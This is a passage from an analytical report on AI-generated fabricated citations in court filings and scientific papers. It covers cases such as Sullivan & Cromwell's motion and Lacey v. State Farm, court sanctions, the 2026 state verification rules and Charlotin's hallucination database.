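The citation review differed from the other safeguards because it gave the firm a second chance to catch what the drafter had missed. Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, suggests that people edit AI-drafted text less heavily, especially when they enter the process late, which would fit the experiments on automation bias. However, the review also missed errors that Dietderich attributed wholly or partly to manual mistakes. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found no more AI errors but found clerical ones, including a citation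 that confused a section of the bankruptcy code with a procedural rule. If reviewers were also missing ordinary human mistakes, the problem was probably superficial review more than a special trust in AI.

Haste may explain why, since this was an emergency motion. According to Glenn's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, the opponents complained that the liquidators had waited until a week before their authority might expire. The liquidators' lawyers replied that they had been waiting for regulatory licences. But Dietderich did not blame the deadline, so this explanation is a guess.

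The letter omits much of what an accident report would include. Dietderich did not name the AI program, as Insurance Journal noted, or the person who used it. Lat, in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, assumes that a junior lawyer was responsible, but his only evidence is that a senior partner is unlikely to do legal research. If the drafter used a public chatbot instead of the firm's own tools, the training requirement would not have blocked access. Dietderich also did not explain what the citation reviewers did, which matters because someone who opened every case and overlooked the discrepancies needs a different remedy from someone who checked only the formatting.

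### What the firm and the court did next

Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion on the day of the letter, with a marked-up version showing the changes. Dietderich accepted responsibility, called Boies Schiller to apologise, and told the court that the firm had begun a full review of how the errors happened. The firm was also considering changes to its training and review processes, though Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* gives no details of them. More training seems poorly suited to the problem, because the people involved had apparently ignored the training they already had.

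Glenn held a hearing on 22 April and granted the corrected motion the next day. His 36-page opinion addresses the opponents' objections in detail but does not mention the AI errors or any sanction. He recognised the foreign proceedings on 11 June and narrowed part of that order a week later, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bankruptcy Litigation Blog*. The liquidators therefore got most of what they wanted, and their argument evidently had not depended on the invented material.

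Patrice's claim that the errors delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks is hard to reconcile with the dates. Two weeks passed between the original motion and the ruling, but the court would have had to hear objections from two sets of opponents anyway. The corrected version reached Glenn only four days before the hearing. The clearest harm was to the firm's reputation, since the legal press and several national newspapers covered the story.

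It probably helped that Dietderich wrote to the court within two days of learning about the problem. Castel had found such prompt disclosure missing in *Mata*. Leniency towards lawyers who promptly disclose their errors is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it also means that lawyers can face no formal penalty for failing to check, even when their firm's own policy treats that failure as a violation.

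Lat notes that Boies Schiller had itself filed a document containing AI errors in 2025. Early in 2026, the firm was representing customers in a proposed class action against Amazon when a lawyer at Just Food Law, another firm on the same side, used generative AI. Law360 reports that Boies Schiller's lawyers failed to catch the resulting errors. Within months of missing those fabrications, the firm caught an opponent's. Different lawyers may have been involved, and two incidents prove little, but the contrast is what one would expect if lawyers read an opponent's brief hoping to find something wrong and an ally's draft hoping it is ready to file, and if that motive affects what they catch.

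### Drafts that pass between firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance case in the federal court in Los Angeles, shows how trust between two firms representing the same client can remove a check. Lat (2025), in *Judicial Notice (05.18.25)*, presented it as a large-firm AI "debacle". A lawyer at Ellis George, one of the plaintiff's two firms, used three AI tools, some made specifically for lawyers, to outline a brief. He sent the outline to the other firm, the much larger K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had supplied the research. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

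Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, wrote in his order that he had found the brief's authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, until he tried to look them up. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When he asked K&L Gates about those two, the lawyers removed them and filed a revised brief that still contained at least half a dozen AI errors.

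The handover meant that each firm could assume the other had checked the citations or would check them. It also left the K&L Gates lawyers unaware that AI had been involved. A policy like Sullivan & Cromwell's, which tells lawyers to verify whatever they receive from an AI program, would have given them no reason to check the outline, because as far as they knew, it came from a colleague. A rule that requires someone to open every citation, whatever its source, applies even if nobody discloses how they did the research.

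Wilner ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 between them and chose not to penalise individual lawyers. That fits how the error arose, because it passed between the firms and either could have caught it. But a shared penalty only partly solves the free-rider problem, since each firm still has some incentive to leave the checking to the other.

In Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal took the opposite approach in *Reddy v. Saroya*. An outside contractor had drafted the written argument, and AI had invented some of the citations. In a passage Wilbur quotes, the court held that the lawyer who filed it "bears ultimate responsibility". According to a headline on the same page, the lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm, but the ban evidently did not stop the contractor. As in *Lacey*, the safeguard covered only work done inside the organisation, while the filing depended on work from outside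 it.

### Co-signers and local counsel

In American courts, a lawyer from another state often needs to involve a local lawyer to appear in a case, and this *local counsel* may have to sign or file the documents. In principle, this means a second reader who knows the court and has a licence at stake looks at every brief before it is filed, but the local lawyer may see it very late.

In a Delaware case, the court itself discovered AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him.

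Other courts have fined local counsel. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming suit over a hoverboard, a lawyer at the large plaintiffs' firm Morgan & Morgan asked the firm's in-house AI program to add case law to a motion. Eight of the nine cases in the motion did not exist. Two more lawyers, one of them local counsel, signed the motion without reading it. Judge Kelly Rankin fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each. In *Lexos v. Overstock* (February 2026), a patent case in Kansas, Judge Julie Robinson also fined lawyers who had co-signed filings without checking them, and she fined local counsel less than the drafter.

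These cases suggest that an extra signature adds little protection unless the signer does something the drafter did not. All the co-signers relied on somebody else's work, just as LoDuca relied on Schwartz. The judges disagreed about how to treat them. A local lawyer who received the brief too late to read it had little real control, but sparing him gives the next one less reason to insist on seeing drafts sooner. A fine gives lawyers that reason but no power over a lead firm that controls the timetable.

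A court could require lead counsel to send local counsel the finished brief and copies of the cited cases a day before filing, and require local counsel to record when the brief arrived. Emergency filings would need an exception, and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion would probably have qualified for it. That exception is a serious weakness, because people are most likely to skip a check in an emergency.

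### Supervisors and firms

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) shows lawyers at a single firm relying on one another. The firm, Butler Snow, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner who said officials had failed to protect him from repeated stabbings. William Cranford drafted two routine motions, and Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford did not check his superior's additions before the motions were filed, and neither did William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was in the signature block. The prisoner's lawyers discovered that the cases did not exist.

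At Butler Snow, the senior lawyer introduced the errors during the review. Firms usually assume that errors start with junior staff and that a senior person catches them. The junior lawyer had the last chance to find the errors, but checking would have meant treating a partner's work as suspect. A second reading works best if it comes after the last change to the text and the reader has permission to doubt whoever made that change.

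Judge Anna Manasco thought that fines were not deterring lawyers from citing invented cases, so she chose heavier sanctions. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and required them to show her order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. The EDRM commentary questioned the breadth of this decision.

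Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow itself. She found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had responded seriously to it. The firm had already warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it for research. Reeves knew about the policy and broke it. Afterwards, the firm hired outside lawyers to check its citations in other cases.

Courts have good reason to treat a careful firm better than a careless one, since otherwise a firm would gain less by being careful. But it is hard to decide what counts as careful. Sullivan & Cromwell and Butler Snow both had written rules that depended on individuals to follow them. If such rules are enough to protect a firm from sanctions, it has little financial reason to spend money on a step that would catch a partner who ignores them. A court could instead ask whether a brief would still have gone out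 if a lawyer had broken the policy, as it would have at both firms.

Some courts have been less lenient towards the organisation or the person in charge. In June 2026 a New York court fined both a lawyer and the lawyer's firm, and in April 2026 a court faulted another lawyer, Lenden Webb, for poor supervision. These rulings place some of the responsibility on people who can change how an office works, but a fined supervisor still decides what to change.

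### Procedures ordered through sanctions

Some judges have begun to specify what lawyers must change. In May 2026, Judge Stacey Neumann of the federal court in Maine sanctioned Kelly Guagenty, a lawyer who had filed AI-generated citations without checking them. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that Neumann ordered her to take a course on generative AI, prove she attended, and create "clear procedures" at her firm to keep it from happening again. In *Lexos*, Robinson ordered one of the lawyers to certify the procedures he had adopted.

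Orders like these use an individual duty to create what may become a structural control. Judges work this way partly because of their legal powers. Rule 11 allows non-monetary directives but limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the offender, or others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. Under the rule, a judge can act against the lawyer or firm responsible for a filing but has no general power to change how the profession works. The resulting reforms reach one office at a time, and only after something has gone wrong there.

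How much they help depends on what the procedures require. An office could satisfy the word "clear" with a memo telling everyone to verify citations. Sullivan & Cromwell had rules that Dietderich described as "clear and rigorous" and a course with tracked attendance, but it still filed the motion. A judge who wanted more could require the office to file copies of the cases, or to attach a log to each brief for a year showing who opened each case and when. Either would give the court evidence about the brief itself, which a record of course attendance does not.

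### Errors that survive a warning

Several lawyers caught filing fabricated citations have filed more soon afterward. An individual duty to verify should be at its strongest then, because the lawyer knows that the tool invents cases and that the court is watching, and faces an obvious penalty.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes two New York cases. In *Flycatcher*, opposing counsel reported that a brief contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. The court ordered the lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him. He put more false citations in his reply and others in a new brief, and argued that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. The judge found bad faith and imposed a default judgment, so the client lost the case. The lawyer in *LeTennier*, whom the court fined $5,000 for fake citations, also kept using flawed research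 methods after his opponents had exposed them.

A federal judge in Massachusetts found inaccurate or fictitious citations and holdings in three filings by one California lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 the judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

Ignorance cannot explain errors made after a warning, and a small expected penalty is not a convincing explanation either. Some of these lawyers may be dishonest or unable to do the work without AI. But *Lacey* involved an established firm with every reason to be careful, and its revised brief also contained fabrications. The K&L Gates lawyers seem to have treated the two cases Wilner asked about as isolated mistakes and removed them without rechecking the rest. This is a common way to correct a document,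 but it fails when a single source has introduced errors throughout.

A simple rule would have dealt with this better than a stern warning. Once anyone finds one invented authority, the firm should treat every citation in the document as unverified and have a different person check them all. Sullivan & Cromwell did something similar in the Prince Group matter, where it found the remaining clerical errors by rechecking all its filings. Courts could require such a recheck before accepting a corrected brief.

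### Judges who withdrew their own opinions

Judges are the last check in litigation, but AI errors have reached their own work too. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and quoted words that did not appear in them. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The state's lawyers noticed that his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

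Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation, and their replies became public that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which his chambers did not allow. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both chambers, staff normally reviewed opinions and checked their citations before publication, but both judges said an early draft had gone onto the public docket before that review.

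This failure differs from the one at Sullivan & Cromwell, where a citation review existed but did not catch the errors. The judges' reviews might have worked well, but no one carried them out, and nothing stopped an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket.

Nobody could easily fine the judges, so the response was mostly to change procedures. Neals replaced his spoken rule against AI with a written one, which is clearer but still relies on each intern to obey it. Wingate went further, requiring a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reached him and staff to print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

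Attaching the cited cases to the draft is a good way to make staff check them. Nobody can print an invented case from Westlaw, so a fabricated citation leaves a gap in the printouts, and the judge can quickly see whether staff have done the work. The reader can also use the printouts to decide whether a real case supports the draft. Patrice recommends a similar process for law firms, in which a junior lawyer prints the cases and checks them line by line, and a more experienced colleague then does it again.

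Wingate's new procedure only partly addresses his own errors. Printed cases would not have revealed that the order named the wrong parties or misquoted a state law. He depends on the second clerk to catch those errors, and the clerk would have to compare the draft with the statute and the case file to do so. The procedure also does not mechanically prevent someone from docketing a draft too early, which is what went wrong. A docketing system that refused any opinion without the judge's recorded approval would address that directly. Neither judge has published figures on what the new steps have caught.

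Invented cases can also get past a judge who has not used AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, and the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted this one. The problem came to light when the wife appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order. The judge was the last check before the order took effect, but he apparently did not verify the citations, which came from a lawyer with an interest in the result.

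### Who found the errors

For eight of these incidents, the table lists which safeguard failed and who eventually noticed. One is *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated.

| Incident | Safeguard that failed | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | AI policy and citation review | Opposing lawyers |
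| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Colleagues' review within the firm | Opposing lawyers |
| *Flycatcher* | The signer's own check | Opposing lawyers |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Co-counsel's review | Special master |
| Delaware brief | Local counsel | Court |
| *Noland* | The signer's own check | Court |
| Judge Neals's opinion | Chambers review, not yet done | Lawyer for the losing side |
| Judge Wingate's order | Chambers review, not yet done | Lawyers for the losing side |

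Opponents found the errors in five of the eight cases, although judges often have clerks and good databases. Opponents are well placed to check a document because they did not write it, they gain from finding a fault in it, and they usually have to look up the cited cases to answer them. Few checks inside a firm combine all three advantages. A firm could imitate them by assigning one lawyer to attack a draft as the other side would.

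Opponents are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard against fabricated citations. In *Noland*, the other side did not notice the false quotations until the court raised the subject. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but declined to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not reported the problem. In *Lacey*, Wilner, rather than the opposing side, discovered the invented cases. Some opponents have no lawyer and may lack access to a legal database. In an uncontested or emergency application, there may be no opponent to read the filing.

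The work also costs money. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, and noted that the lawyer had given the opposing lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Awards like this give opponents more reason to check, but opponents receive them only if they find something and then fight for the money.

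### Why these cases cannot measure how well checks work

Nobody inside the responsible firm or chambers appears in the last column of the table. This is weaker evidence against internal checks than it seems, because court records contain only errors that got through and that someone later noticed. If a reviewer at Sullivan & Cromwell finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, no court hears about it. The records also leave out errors that nobody has found.

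Court records can make an effective citation review look ineffective. Suppose lawyers prepare 1,000 drafts containing a fabricated citation, 900 at firms with a review that catches 90% of them and 100 at firms with no review. The firms with a review file 90 of the bad briefs, and the firms without one file all 100. If courts and opponents notice a fifth of the fabrications, the public record will contain 18 cases from the first group and 20 from the second. Almost half of the known cases would involve a review that failed, even though the review stopped nine out of ten fabrications.

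The co-signers in *Wadsworth* and *Lexos* did not check, but other lawyers may regularly refuse to sign a brief until they have read the cases. Court records cannot show what share of signers do this, so they cannot show whether signers or formal reviews have the higher miss rate.

Some kinds of error also appear in the records more often than others. An opponent can prove in minutes that a case does not exist, but an argument about whether a real case supports a proposition may look like an ordinary legal disagreement. Fabricated citations are therefore likely to be overrepresented relative to misrepresented sources. Incidents at famous firms also get more attention. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion drew detailed coverage from at least half a dozen publications, while a similar letter from a sole practitioner might get none.

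The explanations also call for some caution. Unlike an air-accident investigator, a lawyer who writes to a judge about a false citation has a stake in the answer, because he or she hopes to avoid punishment. A firm also does better if it can point to a sound policy that someone broke. Dietderich's account may be entirely accurate, but it is also the one that best protects the firm. Judges need to decide who was at fault, and they can do that without establishing how many minutes a reviewer spent on each case or how many other briefs were due that day. Those are the facts that would help most in preventing a repetition.

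Within these limits, the cases are good evidence about which safeguards are insufficient. A single failure shows that training, a written policy and a citation review do not guarantee a brief without errors. The cases also show ways that errors reach a filing that the laboratory experiments did not include, such as a partner who adds errors during the review, a handover that hides the use of AI, and a correction that removes only the errors someone complained about.

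A firm would have to record the errors its reviewers catch to learn how often a check succeeds. For each invented case or false quotation, the reviewer would note where it came from, which earlier step missed it and how long the check took. Sullivan & Cromwell promised the court a full review of the errors its reviewers missed. A count of the errors they caught over the same months would show whether the motion was a rare lapse or the first visible sign that the firm's checks work poorly.

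## Whether duties and penalties have reduced fabricated citations

Few firms publish counts of the errors they catch, so the best evidence on the whole legal profession is a count of the errors that courts notice. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began counting these errors in April 2025 to find out whether AI hallucinations were a problem for courts. Hicks's figure of more than 2,000 decisions comes from Charlotin's database.

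### Charlotin's count of court decisions

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions, not filings or penalties. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin does not try to track fake citations that no court discussed.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
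|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The first figure comes from the programmer Willison (2025). He had hoped that publicity about an early case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but now called that hope naive. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), courts wrote about 90% of the 712 decisions in 2025. The October figure comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, and the latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

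The number of decisions in each quarter shows the trend better than a running total, which can only rise. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and regards hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue". He told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

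Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 between 29 December and 23 November, so the other 230 or so must be mostly older decisions that he found later. This means that at the end of 2025 he was missing about a quarter of the earlier decisions he now lists. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 23% more decisions to match the first, so delays in finding decisions could account for that whole difference. The fourth quarter would have to more than double, so delays are a less convincing explanation there, although the newest figures are also the least complete.

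### Why the count cannot show whether sanctions work

The number of decisions in the database has risen for most of the time it has existed, but this doesn't establish that sanctions have failed. The number depends on how many people use AI, how often they file an invented citation, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Of these, only how often they file an invented citation measures whether people are checking.

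Suppose that lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 200 of them (2%) contain a fabrication, and courts issue decisions on a tenth of those. The database gains 20 decisions. Two years later, people file 100,000 such briefs, 1,000 of them (1%) contain a fabrication, and courts issue decisions on a fifth of those. The database gains 200 decisions, ten times as many, although the share of briefs containing a fabrication has halved.

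AI use has grown, but nobody knows by how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) in four state courts. Almost none showed signs of AI-assisted drafting in 2022, but more than a third of those examined from Santa Clara County did in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt-collection cases.

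The same study shows how uncertain such estimates are. Depending on its settings, one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. The researchers calibrated their own method on filings from Charlotin's database, which they could be confident involved AI, and counted the filings that resembled those more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. This method probably misses filings by people who edited the AI's text carefully. Complaints also cite fewer cases than briefs do, so even a perfect count of AI-drafted complaints would be a poor guide to the number of AI-assisted briefs.

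Detection has probably improved too. The ABA Journal reports that a federal court in Mississippi and the federal appeals court in Chicago have faulted lawyers for not catching fake citations in their opponents' filings. A lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the magazine that lawyers who miss them may escape sanctions but still lose the relief they asked for. That gives lawyers a new reason to check their opponents' citations, which would raise the number of fabrications found even if nobody filed more of them.

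The decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. If newer models invent fewer cases, the count will fall even if lawyers check no more than before. It will also fall if judges get used to fake citations and stop commenting on them. Charlotin's explanation is plausible but not certain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority, cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The test is weak evidence about models released since, or about legal tools that search a database before they answer.

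A court could settle the question by drawing a random sample of briefs each quarter and looking up every citation, whether or not anyone had challenged it. It would need about 2,300 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of briefs with a fabricated citation. An automatic lookup could check the citations first. If the court also recorded who filed each brief and whether they used AI, it could tell whether people were checking more or had switched to better tools.

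Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a suggestion by Oliver Roberts that American courts should have to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. Such reports would replace Charlotin's searches and referrals with a complete list of sanctions, but they would not count fabrications that nobody found or briefs without any.

### Which filers courts catch, and what happens to them

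Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by that date.

A duty to verify is a weak safeguard for self-represented people. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites judges who found that these litigants lack access to commercial databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. A free citation lookup would help them more than a larger fine because it would address both problems.

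Judges seem to be more lenient with self-represented people than with lawyers. In late January 2026, the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database involved 28 self-represented people, 21 lawyers and one prosecutor. Sixteen of the 28 self-represented people received only a warning, compared with four of the 21 lawyers. Only five of the 50 decisions led to a fine or an order to pay costs.

American lawyers also pay less often than readers of the headlines might think. In Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers recorded a sum of money, and the median was $3,000. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the lawyer in the earlier example would face an expected fine of about $8 on these figures, rather than $50. The average payment is probably higher than the median because a few were very large, up to $110,204. Even so, the records offer little evidence that courts have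 tried severe penalties and found that they don't work.

The best analysis of which lawyers get caught filing AI errors is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford. It examines 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which the court or the opponent attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were solo practices (65) or firms of two to 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

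Small firms' 90% share of the cases does not show that structural controls work, even though large firms have librarians, database subscriptions and second readers. Pfefferkorn did not compare the firms' share of cases with their share of filings, and she describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. Small firms' rate of fabrications would be the same as large firms' if they filed 90% of all briefs, and three times as high if they filed 75%.

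Even a higher rate could have several explanations. Solo lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little support, and they may use different tools. Of the 34 cases that identified a tool, half involved some version of ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's. The type of practice may also matter, since plaintiffs' lawyers filed the errors in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Large firms may also be better at correcting a mistake before a judge writes about it.

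The analysis has no data on organisational controls, such as whether a firm required a second reading, kept logs of opened cases or ran a citation lookup. A useful study would compare fabricated citations in random samples of briefs from firms of the same size and type of practice, some with an automatic lookup and some without. Butler Snow and K&L Gates appear on Pfefferkorn's list, which confirms only that fabricated citations also occur at large firms.

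Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and all of them worked alone or in small firms. One, a family-court lawyer named William Panichi, appeared in four cases within 30 days. A managing partner might have taken over his filings after the first case, but a solo practice has nobody to do that, so the court or the state bar must intervene.

### The verification rules of 2026

Several American states responded in 2026 by writing the duty to verify into their court rules. The dispute is over whether these rules add anything to the duty lawyers already had.

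New York's court system initially thought new duties would add little. Its AI advisory committee, which has more than 40 members, opposed both banning AI and requiring disclosure of its use. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper" that it contains nothing fictitious, which the committee believed existing rules already required. New York still made the duty explicit. According to LexBlog, a statewide rule in force since 1 June 2026 lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it, but requires them to verify independently that their filings contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other false information.

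The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), issued on 28 May, require people to promise that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", and expressly authorise sanctions for a false representation. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) notes that lawyers there already had to certify that they accepted responsibility for what they signed, but that the new promise also binds people without a lawyer. In a later administrative order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) said it had also wanted a single statewide approach, because local courts had imposed differing rules on disclosure and certification.

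Connecticut's judges went further on penalties, with a rule that lawyers and self-represented people must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI or risk sanctions that could end their case, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The state's two higher courts adopted their own rules, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*. Couloumbis (2026) reported in November, in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is weighing a verification rule. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one.

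Some critics think such rules are redundant. Jonathan Tropp, a lawyer quoted in Day Pitney's *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys* (2026), called it "ironic" that courts felt they needed a rule to do what was "very clearly already within their power". National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that inconsistent local orders, with penalties ranging from warnings to fines of nearly $60,000, have done little, and calls for a nationwide rule that deters more.

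Tropp's objection is strong for lawyers, since anyone who ignored the existing duty can ignore a second one. It is weaker for self-represented people, many of whom have never heard of Rule 11. A warning above the signature line that AI invents cases may be how they first learn of the problem. Pfefferkorn thinks wider awareness could reduce incidents, but predicts that some lawyers will certify that they understand AI's flaws and still file a brief containing AI errors.

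The wording also affects which errors the rules cover. Connecticut's verification duty applies to material that AI produced, so it might not have helped in *Lacey*, where K&L Gates did not know that AI had been used. Florida's promise covers every authority, whatever its source, but it is less clear whether a real case is "accurately cited" when it is cited for something it does not hold. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a Texas proposal that would also have signers represent that their quotations and holdings are not fabricated, which would cover more of the errors that looking up a case does not catch.

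A different proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina, by Shay Elbaum, comes closer to a structural control, because it would require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. Most people who looked for a copy of an invented case would discover that the case did not exist. The rule would need to specify where the copy must come from, since Schwartz and LoDuca responded to a similar order in *Mata* by attaching text that ChatGPT had made up.

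The new rules cannot explain the fall in Charlotin's count during the first half of 2026, because New York, Florida and Connecticut adopted them only at the end of May or in June. They probably explain little of the fall in the third quarter, since a court usually rules on a brief weeks or months after someone files it. In *Mata* the gap was almost four months. A researcher could test the rules by sampling briefs from before and after June 2026, both in these three states and in states without new rules, and comparing the change. If the rules work, fabrications should fall faster in New York, Florida and Connecticut than elsewhere.

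### Invented references in science

Scientific publishing has a measurement of fabricated citations that courts lack. Scientists, like lawyers, are responsible for what they cite, and anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including papers in which nobody had suspected a problem.

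The papers came from three collections of *preprints*, which are papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. The researchers first searched for each reference's title in two large scholarly indexes and found matches for 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the titles that were still unmatched.

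Some real references still had no match because of formatting problems or gaps in the indexes. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as fabricated.

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
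| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine, after peer review | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This estimate holds only if nothing besides AI made references harder to match after 2022. Invented references were also more common in fields and papers whose writing showed stronger signs of AI use, which supports the link to AI.

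The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects newer tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically. In science, fabrications became more common while the tools improved, at least until August 2025, which is a reason for caution about Charlotin's explanation for the decline in court cases. Better tools may produce fewer fabricated references per use, but the total could still rise if many more people use them or if users stop checking.

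The study also suggests that most of the damage does not come from a few reckless people. The share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which some, but no more than 10%, had no match rose by 3.6 points. Most affected papers therefore contain a few invented references among many real ones. An arXiv paper has about 30 references on average, so at the August 2025 rate a reader who looked up every one would find about one fabrication in every eight or nine papers. In the experiments on visual search, people begin to miss targets that are this rare. Checking a sample does not help much, because a reader who looks up five of 30 references has a one-in-six chance of finding a single fake.

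Researchers whose papers contain fabricated citations resemble the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's analysis in some ways. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of fabricated citations than large ones. The second result is surprising if people check less when they share responsibility. Perhaps an extra author catches errors, or perhaps inexperienced researchers are more likely to work alone. By 2025, the less experienced authors' output on arXiv had also nearly doubled relative to that of the comparison group.

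### How invented references pass moderators and reviewers

Moderators, with some help from software, screen preprints before they appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in 30,981 rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. But because moderators reject only a small part of what they receive, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still passed moderation.

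Journals did no better at catching invented references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure leaves out any papers that editors rejected because of their references. If both checks had these miss rates and worked independently, about two-thirds of invented references would get through both.

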